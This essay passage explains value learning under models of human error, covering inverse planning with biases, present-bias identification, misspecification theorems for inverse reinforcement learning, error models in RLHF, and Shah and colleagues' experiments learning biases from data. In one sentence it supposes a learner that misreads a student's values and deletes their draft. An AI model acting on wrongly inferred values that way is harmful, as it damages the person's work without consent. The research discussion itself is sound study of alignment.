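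*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models limited attention. Its simulated driver chooses which objects on the road to think about, weighing a better drive against a fixed penalty for each object it considers, and then plans as if the other objects didn't exist. A bias can make some objects easier to overlook, as when someone used to driving in southern California ignores ice. In one scenario, a driver with a moderate bias crosses one patch of ice and avoids another, while a driver with a strong bias crosses both and risks skidding into parked cars.

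Here the observer already knows the reward function and tries to infer the bias. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and gave the observer 125 drives by each. The observer estimated the tendency to ignore traffic cones quite well, but was less accurate about the tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty is 10 for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, so drivers have such a strong reason to consider parked cars that a bias against doing so seldom changes their behavior. The biases that could cause the most damage were therefore the hardest to detect, even though the observer knew the drivers' goal.

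Better-chosen situations might expose such biases. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) uses the theory of experimental design to look for environments that reveal the limits on someone's planning. Amin and Singh had designed environments to reveal rewards, but assumed perfect planning.

### How a bias can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, provided the observer knows the bias.

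The clearest example takes place on a frozen lake. Two squares offer rewards, and falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10. A step goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips sideways otherwise. The person stands near a hole, with one reward above and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole first, whichever reward is bigger, while an optimist thinks they won't slip and heads straight for the bigger one.

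| Value of the upper and lower rewards | Rational person's first move | Optimist's first move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 1 | Away from the hole | Up |
| 1 and 4 | Away from the hole | Down |

An observer who starts out thinking the two reward functions equally likely learns nothing from the rational person's move, but can tell from the optimist's move which one is correct. The *mutual information* between reward function and behaviour is how much, on average, seeing the behaviour reduces the observer's uncertainty about the reward function. Here it is 0 bits for the rational person and 1 bit for the optimist.

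Suppose, for example, that going straight for a reward of 4 carries a 10% chance of falling into the hole, so the odds against falling are 9 to 1. With ω = 0.1, optimism multiplies those odds by exp(0.1 × 14), or about 4, so the person thinks the risk is below 3%. Chan and colleagues set ω to 3.16, at which the optimist hardly considers the hole.

Random errors can be informative as well. A perfectly rational superintendent replaces an engine whether that saves $2,000 or $20, so we can't infer from his choice how strongly he prefers replacing it. A noisily rational superintendent errs more often when less is at stake, so an observer who knows β can infer the strength of his preference from his error rate. Chan and colleagues prove that, in some environments, a noisily rational person's policy identifies the reward function completely, while a rational person's policy provides no information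 about it.

The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed. Identifying one of four equally likely reward functions takes two bits of information. The observer gained about one bit from drivers who planned three steps ahead, 0.8 from those who planned five, and almost none from those who planned seven.

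A bias helps us infer people's values when it makes people with different values behave differently in a situation where rational people would all behave the same way. It can also hide differences in values, as it did at junction 1, where the short-sighted walker's choice revealed nothing about café B.

In small random environments, Chan and colleagues found that at some strength, every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses made behaviour more informative about the reward function than perfect rationality did. But an observer who assumed that a biased demonstrator was noisily rational could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still worked better than assuming noisy rationality. The demonstrators were all simulated, because the researchers would have had no independent record of real people's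 true reward functions.

### What economists have to assume

Economists have found that, without further restrictions, records of choices aren't enough to recover preferences, beliefs and attitudes to time together. Rawat and Rust explain this by counting the unknowns. In the earlier case of 10 states and 3 actions, the policy provides only 20 independent numbers from which to determine 321 unknowns: 20 rewards, 300 beliefs about where each action leads, and the discount factor.

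The usual remedy starts with *rational expectations*, the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which an economist can estimate from the record. Economists often also assume they know the discount factor. If they then assume the reward for one "anchor" action in each state, they can calculate every other reward exactly. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly, but the other rewards are wrong too, and its predictions for new conditions may be as well.

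Assuming rational expectations rules out the false beliefs that Evans and colleagues wanted to infer. Economists can infer beliefs if they assume the rewards instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that the server's reward was 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. After placing some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

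For present bias, economists generally use a simpler formula than the hyperbolic curve. It multiplies all future rewards by an extra factor b, which is 1 for someone without the bias and lower for someone with it:

value = r₀ + b(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

This reduces the planner to two unknown numbers, b and γ. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that these can't be found from choices alone. If the anchor action's reward is set to zero, then for any values of b and γ, exactly one reward function reproduces the observed choices. Even with only two unknowns in the planner, much the same problem remains as in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, which allowed any planner.

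Abbring and colleagues narrow the possibilities further with *exclusion restrictions*, assumptions that something affects the future without affecting today's reward. Suppose two buses need the same repair, but the company will scrap one much sooner. If the superintendent feels the same about doing either repair today, any difference in how he treats the two buses must come from how much he cares about later months. Two such restrictions usually leave only a finite number of possible pairs of b and γ.

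Estimating the two numbers separately takes at least three periods. With only one period left after the choice, the person multiplies its reward by bγ, so their choices reveal only the product. Even with more periods, Abbring and colleagues found that data determine the product well but each factor poorly, because a change in one can nearly offset a change in the other. They suggest looking directly for preference reversals, or for people who restrict their own future choices, for instance by locking up their savings.

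These results apply to sophisticated planners. An observer may not know whether someone is sophisticated or naive. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) gives a two-period example in which both kinds of planner make the same poor choice for different reasons.

Delay is an especially poor guide to present bias. In a made-up example, someone has two days to file a tax return and files on the first day a quarter of the time. They may be present-biased. If filing is equally likely to take any time from 0 to 4 hours, and they count tomorrow's expected 2 hours as only 1, they file on the first day only when it takes less than an hour. But an unbiased person would also file on the first day a quarter of the time if filing took 1 hour on a quarter of days and 2 hours on the rest, because waiting makes sense unless today is a quick day.

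Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove a general version. They assume that the costs and benefits of doing the task are drawn at random each day from the same distribution, and that the observer knows the exact probability of finishing on each day. If that probability never falls as the deadline approaches, then for any amount of present bias, some distribution of costs and benefits would produce the observed probabilities, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive.

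Assuming a particular shape for the payoff distribution gives an estimate of b, but the estimate can easily be wrong. In one example, the person has no present bias, so b is 1. An analyst who knows the mean and variance of the payoffs but assumes one of four standard shapes instead of the true one estimates b at between 0.56 and 0.82. Some of these wrong models fit so closely that an analyst with ordinary data would have trouble noticing the error. More informative data can help. If the analyst also knows the long-run discount factor and what a sophisticated person would pay each day to keep their options open, 20 days of data are enough to estimate b closely in the same example, though five are not.

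### Driving across a city and designing one

The experiments with cafés, mazes and merging cars fit Christiano's view that simple error models can work in narrow domains such as driving. The researchers could list the possible goals, knew what each action would do, and could describe the mistakes fairly well with a few numbers. But even in these small settings, the observer often needed extra assumptions to separate a bias from a preference.

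He expects such models to fail for city design, which has almost none of these advantages. Suppose a planner puts a motorway through the centre. The planner may care more about drivers than about the people who live there, or may have underestimated how much traffic a new road attracts. Perhaps other cities were building motorways, or the mayor wanted something finished before an election. Some of these reasons reflect values, some reflect errors, and some could reflect either. Cities build too few central motorways for anyone to compare hundreds of similar choices, as an economist can with buses. A learner equipped only with hyperbolic discounting would have to explain the whole decision by impatience, random noise or a liking for motorways.

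## When the assumed errors are the wrong ones

A model of a person is *misspecified* when the person's true planner isn't among those the learner considers. For example, a learner that allows only for hyperbolic discounting has a misspecified model of anyone who also forgets things.

Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, points out that machine learning is good at predicting things that appear in the data, such as whether a photo shows a dog or a cat, but much less reliable about *latent variables*, which the model uses but nobody observes. If the model is wrong, the learner may give these variables whatever values compensate for the model's errors. A reward function is a latent variable, so a learner can predict someone's behaviour well and still be badly wrong about what they want.

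In a note introducing Steinhardt's essay, Shah suggests that designers could improve a hand-written model of human bias as they noticed its failures. But they may not notice those failures if the model's predictions are good.

Economists have the same problem. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, call misspecification the norm in models with more facts to match than unknown numbers to estimate. If such a model were correct, different estimation methods would all estimate the same quantity and differ only in precision, but when it is wrong, each method estimates a different quantity.

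### Right about the behaviour, wrong about the person

Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a learner that doesn't model forgetting may infer that they intend to keep resetting them.

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), a robot doesn't realise that a shopper couldn't judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits, so it learns that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the person chooses the best option they have, but by their own values it is worse than every other option the learner thinks they had. The learner then shifts its estimate of their values strongly towards the opposite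 of what they are.

Steinhardt and Evans give an example of procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she either works, which gives her a reward of −1 and finishes the paper, or relaxes, which gives her a reward of 0. Finishing earns her a reward R a little later, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. She relaxes for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth. A perfect planner would instead work on the first day if R is comfortably above 1, and never work if R is below 1.

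One learner assumes that Alice plans optimally apart from some unknown amount of random noise. After she relaxes for six days, it is very confident that R is below 1, meaning that she doesn't care enough about the paper to write it. A rough calculation shows why. Someone who wanted the paper written would gain nothing by waiting, so noise would give them at most a 1 in 2 chance of relaxing on any given day, and at most a 1 in 64 chance of relaxing six days in a row. Someone who didn't care would relax nearly every day. When Alice finally works, the learner attributes all her choices to heavy noise, and its estimate of R returns to roughly where it started.

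Another learner also considers hyperbolic discounting, and it never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care. Suppose, for illustration, that R is 2.5 and arrives the day after she works, and that she is a naive planner with k = 1. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33, so she puts it off. She makes the same comparison every day until the ninth, when she can no longer postpone the work and does it because 0.25 is better than nothing. With the other numbers unchanged, anyone with an R between 2 and 3 would do the same.

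Alice's behaviour at least looks odd to a learner that assumes noisy optimality, but a wrong theory can also fit the record almost perfectly. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that thinks this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A learner that understands the goal can get all 100 days right, but if it wrongly expects the person to rest on three of the days, it gets only 97 right, fewer than the learner that has their values wrong. The wrong theory fails when a shortcut to the goal appears, because it predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task.

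One objection is that looking at behaviour in more detail would favour the correct theory, since people study differently for an exam than for fun. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable, but point out that a similar expectation had failed in language modelling. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, yet the models that best predicted the next word mostly treated text as a simple sequence. The available records also tend to leave out the long-term outcome. A website's logs may show someone reading course notes every evening, but not the exam they passed or the internship it led to.

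More varied observations don't always help either. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including ones he has never been in. People reject that theory because of what they know about addiction.

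In a simulation by Chan and colleagues, a learner wrongly assumed that a simulated person was noisily rational. The person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward, unaware of another one further away. The learner concluded that the nearby reward couldn't be much smaller than the distant one.

### Which mistakes are harmless

If every model of a person is a little wrong, the question is how wrong it can be before the inferred values are wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for a learner with unlimited data. The learner assumes a planner f, but the person actually uses a planner g. The learner sees the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward function, and settles on some reward function R_h that explains it:

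f(R_h) = g(R*)

The model f is *robust* to g if every R_h that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R*, whatever R* may be. Skalse and Abate also require f to yield a reward function equivalent to R* when f is itself correct, and to be able to produce every policy g can produce. They use two standards of equivalence. The looser one requires the two reward functions to have the same best policies in the environment, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

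- Theorem 3.1 concerns models that give every action some chance, make the best actions the likeliest, and can produce any policy that gives every action some chance. Such a model is robust by the looser standard exactly when g is another planner that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the likeliest.
- By Theorem 3.2, noisy rationality is robust by the stricter standard exactly when g is noisy rationality with a different β. That β can even depend on the person's reward function.
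- By Theorem 3.4, the same goes for maximum causal entropy and the weight it puts on randomness.
- By Theorem 3.3, optimal planning isn't robust to any misspecification, even by the looser standard.

Assuming the wrong noise level is harmless because it only rescales the inferred preferences. Suppose a superintendent values replacing an engine 2 units more than keeping it and has a β of 0.5, so the odds that he replaces it are exp(1) to 1. An observer who assumes that β is 1 will infer a difference of 1 unit. The observer will halve every other preference too, which leaves their order unchanged.

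Theorem 3.1 allows much stranger planners than noisy rationality, but it assumes that the best action is always the most likely one. Under that assumption, we can find the best policy for the person's environment just by copying what they do most often in each state. Inferring values helps when the person's usual choice is a mistake, but the theorem excludes those cases. At junction 1, for instance, the short-sighted walker usually goes to café A, although café B is better.

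### Discount factors and slippery ground

The learner has to get the discount factor and the transition function exactly right. Theorem 3.7 covers any model that returns the same policy for two reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. Such a model isn't robust, even by the looser standard, to a person who plans in the same way with a different discount factor, unless actions in the environment make no difference to what happens next. Similarly, a model that returns the same policy when reward is redistributed between possible next states isn't robust to a person who plans with a different transition function. Both results apply to optimal planning, noisy rationality and maximum causal entropy.

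Skalse and Abate presumed in that paper that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct answer. To check this, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They remove the parts of each reward function that can't affect the ranking of policies, scale what is left to the same size, and halve the ordinary distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in reverse. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. A model is ε-robust if the learner's answer is always within ε of the truth, with side conditions like those above.

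Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper describes exactly which errors a model tolerates. It covers models, including noisy rationality and maximum causal entropy, that give two reward functions the same policy only if the distance between them is 0. Such a model f is ε-robust to a different planner g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R

where t is some alteration that never moves a reward function by more than ε. In other words, the person has to behave exactly as the model would predict for someone with slightly different values.

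Theorem 4 shows that even a slightly wrong discount factor violates this condition. If a model is unaffected by potential shaping and uses the discount factor γ₁, while the person uses a different factor γ₂, the model isn't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, however close the two factors are. This holds in every environment where actions matter, and for any discount factor used to compare the reward functions.

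For example, suppose someone can take a loan that pays them 900.5 now and costs them 1,000 next year, or turn it down and get 0. By their considered values, something a year away should count for 0.901 of its size, so the loan is worth 900.5 − 901 = −0.5. But they are slightly too impatient and plan with a factor of 0.900, which makes the loan seem worth 900.5 − 900 = +0.5. If they are noisily rational with a β of 1, they take it 62% of the time. A learner that assumes they plan with a factor of 0.901, an error of 0.001, concludes that taking the loan is worth +0.5 to them. Since borrowing is the only decision here, the learner has ranked every policy in the reverse of the true order, and its answer is at the maximum distance of 1.

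Theorem 5 is the same result for transition functions. If a model ignores redistribution, then it isn't ε-robust to any error in the transition function, however small, for any ε below 0.5. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where someone who tries to step right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal chance. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Stepping right is worth 1 on average under both, so the learner can't tell from someone's behaviour on the slippery grid which is correct. On firm ground, where every step goes straight, stepping right is worth 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

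Theorems 2 and 3 cover small errors of any kind in the policy, including those that come from having too few observations. Theorem 2 concerns changes of size δ or less that result in a policy the model can still produce. A model is ε-robust to all such changes exactly when reward functions more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart. In a continuous model, such as noisy rationality, small changes in the rewards make only small changes in the policy. By Theorem 3, no continuous model meets Theorem 2's condition for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0, if the candidates include all reward functions of some given size.

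People who are nearly indifferent show why. With a β of 1, someone who prefers café B to café A by 0.01 chooses B slightly more than half the time, and someone with the opposite preference slightly less. A tiny error in estimating their policies is enough to reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate don't find this case very worrying in itself. But ruling out small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because large rewards can nearly cancel out, as in the loan example.

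### Why better models usually help

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also begin with a worst case. They describe the reward function by a few numbers, θ, and measure the model's error by its *divergence* from the person's policy. Divergence is a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts choices made according to another.

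Their Theorem 2 covers decisions with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any model, any set of recorded actions and any tolerance, there is a possible person whose policy diverges from the model by less than the tolerance in every state and under every reward function. The recorded actions are the most likely ones for this person, yet the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible. The person in the proof is very contrived, and might be inexplicably fond of turning the wheel by exactly the recorded angles, but only if they have one particular reward function.

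Theorem 3 excludes such people by assuming that the policies are *strongly log-concave*. This means that, as θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability always curves downwards, by at least some amount c. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as θ rises can't become more attractive again later. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption,

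average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Halving the model's average divergence halves the limit on the squared error. The average covers only the states the person visits under their true reward function. The assumption behind this limit doesn't always hold. Hong and colleagues give an example on a small grid where going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

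They also work out limits for particular biases. For a person with discount factor γ* and a model with discount factor γ̃,

divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

This bound shrinks to zero along with the error, unlike Skalse and Abate's distance, but it can be far too loose to be useful. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is about 167. A model that assigned equal probability to all five actions would have a divergence of at most 1.6. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound.

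In one set of experiments, simulated people crossed small grids to reach a goal of unknown value, with lava along the way and a smaller reward closer by. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In another set, they flew a simulated lunar lander to a pad whose position the learner had to infer, and either misjudged the effect of their thrusters or hadn't finished learning to fly. In all these experiments, when the divergence was small, the error in the inferred reward was small too.

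Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the lander game and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. When the researchers started with a near-optimal model of the players and gradually mixed in more of the imitation, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. This test was favourable because each step moved the model directly towards the players' actual policy. A designer who adds biases one at a time from a psychology textbook can't count on steady improvement, because correcting one error in the model can expose another that the first had been cancelling out.

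Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the ordinary distance between reward functions. Doubling every reward produces a distant function by this measure without changing what the person wants, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but have opposite meanings. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume the data identify one reward function and leave their log-concavity assumption mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues list the same limitations themselves.

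The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, so a single bad case breaks it. Their distance also doesn't depend on how much is at stake. In the loan example, the learner gets the order completely backwards, but the mistake costs 0.5 on sums of around 1,000. An error of 0.001 in the discount factor can't change the value of such a loan by more than 1, as long as no payment is above 1,000.

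Hong and colleagues also gave their learners much more information about the reward. In each experiment, the learner had to infer only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so it couldn't infer extra rewards that cancel out over time. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate reward functions in this way may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one is still included. For example, if only one move in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best.

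I expect Hong and colleagues are right that a better model of the pilot gives a better estimate of the goal when the task is landing a spacecraft on a pad. Ambitious value learning can't narrow down the possible goals as much, because nobody knows what form a person's values take. Better models of human error will probably still help on average, but nobody can say how good a model has to be before a machine can safely rely on the values it infers.

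### The error model inside preference training

Training language models on human comparisons relies on an error model too. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward function r to these choices, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, in the two-option form that T-REX applied to rankings, with a β added:

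P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(a) − r(b))))

This formula is also called the Bradley–Terry model. According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), it is the most common way to model human feedback, probably because people do make more mistakes when two options are close in value.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that developers usually use one fixed β for every person and every comparison, which treats all errors as random noise. Their example of a systematic error is the Linda problem, in which people read about a young woman who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

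If three people in four prefer the wrong answer to a question, a noisy rationality model with a β of 1 assigns that answer a reward about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) higher than the right answer's. Collecting more comparisons makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

Horter and colleagues try to solve the problem by varying β. A language model estimates the probability D that a given choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the formula

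β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

then gives suspicious choices a β near 0 and the rest a β near 1. Here θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the example with three wrong choices for every right one, the right answer ends up with the higher reward only if β for the wrong choices is less than a third of β for the right ones.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions designed to bring out biases, one of 205 questions and one of 30,000 test cases. Models trained this way preferred the biased answers significantly less often and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But the researchers simulated the human choices, by default choosing the biased answer three times out of four. The questions also had known better answers, which most things people ask a language model to write don't have. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the cases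 where the language model got the direction of the bias backwards.

Other errors come from assuming that a single reward function lies behind all the choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people sometimes prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality matters most in each comparison. No reward function can rank the answers that way. The paper also cites a proof that when annotators want different things, their choices between pairs of answers can't reveal the mix of preferences among them. To reveal it, they would have to rank at least three answers at a time.

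*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that fitting the wrong model can reverse a conclusion. Its constructed example compares two answers, a and b, with two others, c and d. Averaging the log-odds of the true preferences between the groups favours a and b, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards give them the lower average score. The example depends on one very lopsided pair, in which people prefer b to d 98% of the time. If we count wins instead, a and b win only about 48% of the comparisons with c and d, so the fitted rewards look less unreasonable.

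There is less evidence from real people. *RoDiF* (2026), which describes a way to train robots on human preferences, cites a 2024 study by Knox and colleagues that found the usual model, which predicts people's choices from total reward, inconsistent with how people choose. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches its goal. Two short clips in which it doesn't reach the goal have the same total reward, so the model predicts an even split, although people would presumably prefer the clip in which the robot is heading toward the goal. *RoDiF* instead assumes that people judge each step by how it compares with the best one available.

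*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the conditions in which paid annotators work could shift their choices systematically. It proposes ways to test for this effect but doesn't show that it occurs.

*Cheems* (2025), a project to build reward models for Chinese, measured two possible biases in its annotators. The annotators didn't significantly favour either the first or the second answer. They tended to choose the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was large, but neither tendency was very pronounced. This is some evidence against large biases of either kind, at least among these annotators. It doesn't show whether choosing longer answers is an error, because a longer answer is sometimes more useful.

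## Learning the errors from data

Designers who can't say which errors people make could have the machine learn them from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) was the first real test of this idea. It used a neural network to learn both how simulated people plan and what they want at the same time.

Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student underestimated the work, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. A learner that allows only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. Shah and colleagues thought it hopeless to know in advance exactly which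 bias a person is showing, so they wanted to learn the bias from data. Theorem 1 shows that data alone isn't enough for this, so they looked for assumptions that would help without specifying a particular bias.

### The same planner on every map

They first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. In practice, one neural network has to stand in for the person's planner on thousands of maps, each with its own walls and rewards. Shah told Filan that he couldn't define "the same" formally, because a planner with a separate rule for every map would still count as one planner. He relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions, which makes thousands of separate rules unlikely.

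The assumption is strong, since people probably have different rules of thumb, and so different biases, for different kinds of task. It also leaves the negated pair untouched, because always seeking the lowest reward is as simple a rule as always seeking the highest. Shah and colleagues therefore add one of two further assumptions:

- **The person is close to optimal.** This excludes the negated planner, which is about as far from optimal as a planner can be.
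- **The learner knows the person's rewards on some tasks.** Suppose it knows that café B is worth 10 and the pit −10, and it sees someone walk to café B. A planner that seeks the lowest reward would have predicted a walk into the pit, so the learner can reject it. If the person plans the same way elsewhere, the learner can reject it there too.

Both assumptions add something that behaviour doesn't contain. The first is a normative assumption. The second, known rewards, requires somebody to say what the person wanted in those tasks, even though it looks more like data. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because a second ticket doubles the chance of winning and so should be worth as much as the first, however people feel about money. But that holds only for people who weigh probabilities as the standard theory says they should, and in the Allais paradox many people don't. So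 even these rewards would depend on an assumption about the planner.

### A planner that gradient descent can adjust

On a small map, a computer can plan perfectly by *value iteration*. It starts by giving every square a value of zero. For each square and each action, it then adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the squares where the action might lead. The square's new value is the total for its best action. The computer repeats this until the values settle, and each round spreads the value of a reward one step further across the map.

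A *value iteration network* is a neural network with the same layout as value iteration. One layer takes weighted sums over neighbouring squares, and another picks the highest total among the actions. In this experiment, the pair repeats ten times. Training can change the weights. For example, a network that puts too much weight on the square a step is aimed at will plan like someone who underestimates the chance of slipping.

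Write the network as f(w, r; θ), where w is the map, r the rewards and θ the weights. It returns a probability for each action in each square. The measure of error is how badly these probabilities predict the person's policy π, added up over all the maps:

L = Σ mismatch between f(wᵢ, rᵢ; θ) and πᵢ

Every part of the network is *differentiable*, so a computer can work out how a tiny change in any weight or reward would change L. Gradient descent uses this to make many small changes that reduce L. It can learn the planner by adjusting the weights with the rewards fixed, learn what the person wants by adjusting the rewards with the weights fixed, or adjust both at once.

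When some rewards are known, the method has two steps:

1. On the maps with known rewards, adjust the weights until the network reproduces the person's policies.
2. Freeze the weights. On the other maps, adjust the rewards until the network again reproduces what the person does.

When no rewards are known, the method assumes that the person is close to optimal and has three steps:

1. Invent random maps and rewards, compute the optimal policies by ordinary value iteration, and train the network to imitate them. The network has seen no human behaviour yet.
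2. Freeze the weights and find the rewards that best explain the person's policies.
3. Starting from those weights and rewards, adjust both together.

The assumption that the person is close to optimal is built in only by starting training from an optimal planner. Small steps from there will probably reach a slightly biased planner that fits the data long before they reach the negated one. But nothing in L keeps the planner near its start, so the strength of the assumption depends on how long training runs and how large its steps are. Filan suggested a penalty for moving away from the optimal weights, and Shah agreed that this would probably be easier to control.

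### Twelve simulated people

Shah and colleagues used random maps of 14 by 14 squares, with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. Steps sometimes slipped sideways. They simulated six kinds of person: an optimal planner, a short-sighted planner, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and people who overestimated or underestimated the chance that their steps would succeed. Each kind had two versions, one that always took the action it rated best and one that chose with Boltzmann noise.

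For each of these twelve demonstrators, the learner had 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one map. The method with known rewards used 7,000 of them to learn the planner and then inferred the rewards on the other 1,000. The joint method had no rewards for any of the 8,000, but also trained on 7,000 simulated optimal policies. For comparison, two other learners used the same kind of network, one trained to imitate an optimal planner and the other a noisily rational one. Neither was adjusted to the demonstrator.

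The researchers scored each learner by having a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and measuring what share of the maximum possible true reward it earned. They also tested how often the learned planner and rewards predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls moved. The table averages both measures over the twelve demonstrators, with ten runs for each.

| Learner | Share of the maximum reward | Actions predicted correctly |
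| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumes optimal planning | 67.0% | 59% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 59% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 60% |
| Learns both together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 61% |
| Learns both together, without that start | 2.6% | 69% |

On average, both methods that made a further assumption beat the learners with a fixed planner, but the averages make learning biases look more successful than it was. The learner that assumed optimality averaged 86.6% with the six noise-free demonstrators but did badly with the noisy ones, scoring only 8.5% for the optimal planner with added noise. The learner that assumed noisy rationality averaged 84.8% with the noisy demonstrators. Joint learning averaged 87.0% with the noise-free demonstrators and 85.8% with the noisy ones. A designer who knew only whether a person was noisy could have done almost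 as well by picking the matching standard assumption.

Known rewards made a big difference for two demonstrators, the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. For these two, the method scored 98.5% and 98.8%, while no other learner in the table scored above 78%. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the network learned a systematic bias. For the other ten demonstrators, the method averaged 87.7%, and learning with the matching standard assumption averaged 87.6%.

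Shah had expected known rewards to help much more. He and his colleagues think the joint method kept up with the method that had known rewards because only the joint method started from an optimal planner, which described most of the simulated people well.

By the time he spoke to Filan, Shah mostly agreed that noisy rationality is a reasonable default, even though it has trouble with mistakes that someone makes every time.

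### Good predictions from useless values

Without the optimal start, joint learning recovered almost none of the reward. Shah told Filan that optimising random rewards on these maps should score near zero, because rewards and penalties roughly balance. The published score is 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards had almost nothing to do with the demonstrator the learner was watching.

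Yet this learner predicted actions better than any of the others, for all twelve demonstrators. It got 69% right on average, which is a good score because several actions are often equally good and the learner can't predict which one the person will pick. The walls had moved, so it couldn't have done this by memorising the policies. Its planner and reward function together described behaviour well, although the reward function was useless as a goal. Ordinary training had produced a pair very like the ones Armstrong and Mindermann built by hand for their argument.

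A designer who chose between these learners by how well they predicted people would have picked the one whose inferred values were worst. Presumably it predicted well because its planner didn't have to seek high rewards, so training could use the reward numbers to encode whatever helped predict the next step.

### What the neural planner cost

To see how much they had lost by planning with a neural network, Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner, a smoothed version of value iteration. For the noise-free optimal demonstrator, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, against 86.9% for learning from known rewards and 88.5% for joint learning. (The paper's text gives 86.2% for joint learning, but in its full results that figure belongs to a variant that alternates between adjusting the planner and adjusting the rewards.)

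The exact planner beat both learning methods on the five biased, noise-free demonstrators, even though it ignored their biases. For example, it scored 96.1% for the naive discounter and 87.5% for the short-sighted planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural planner's errors outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. They expected that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need to combine learning with existing knowledge of human biases.

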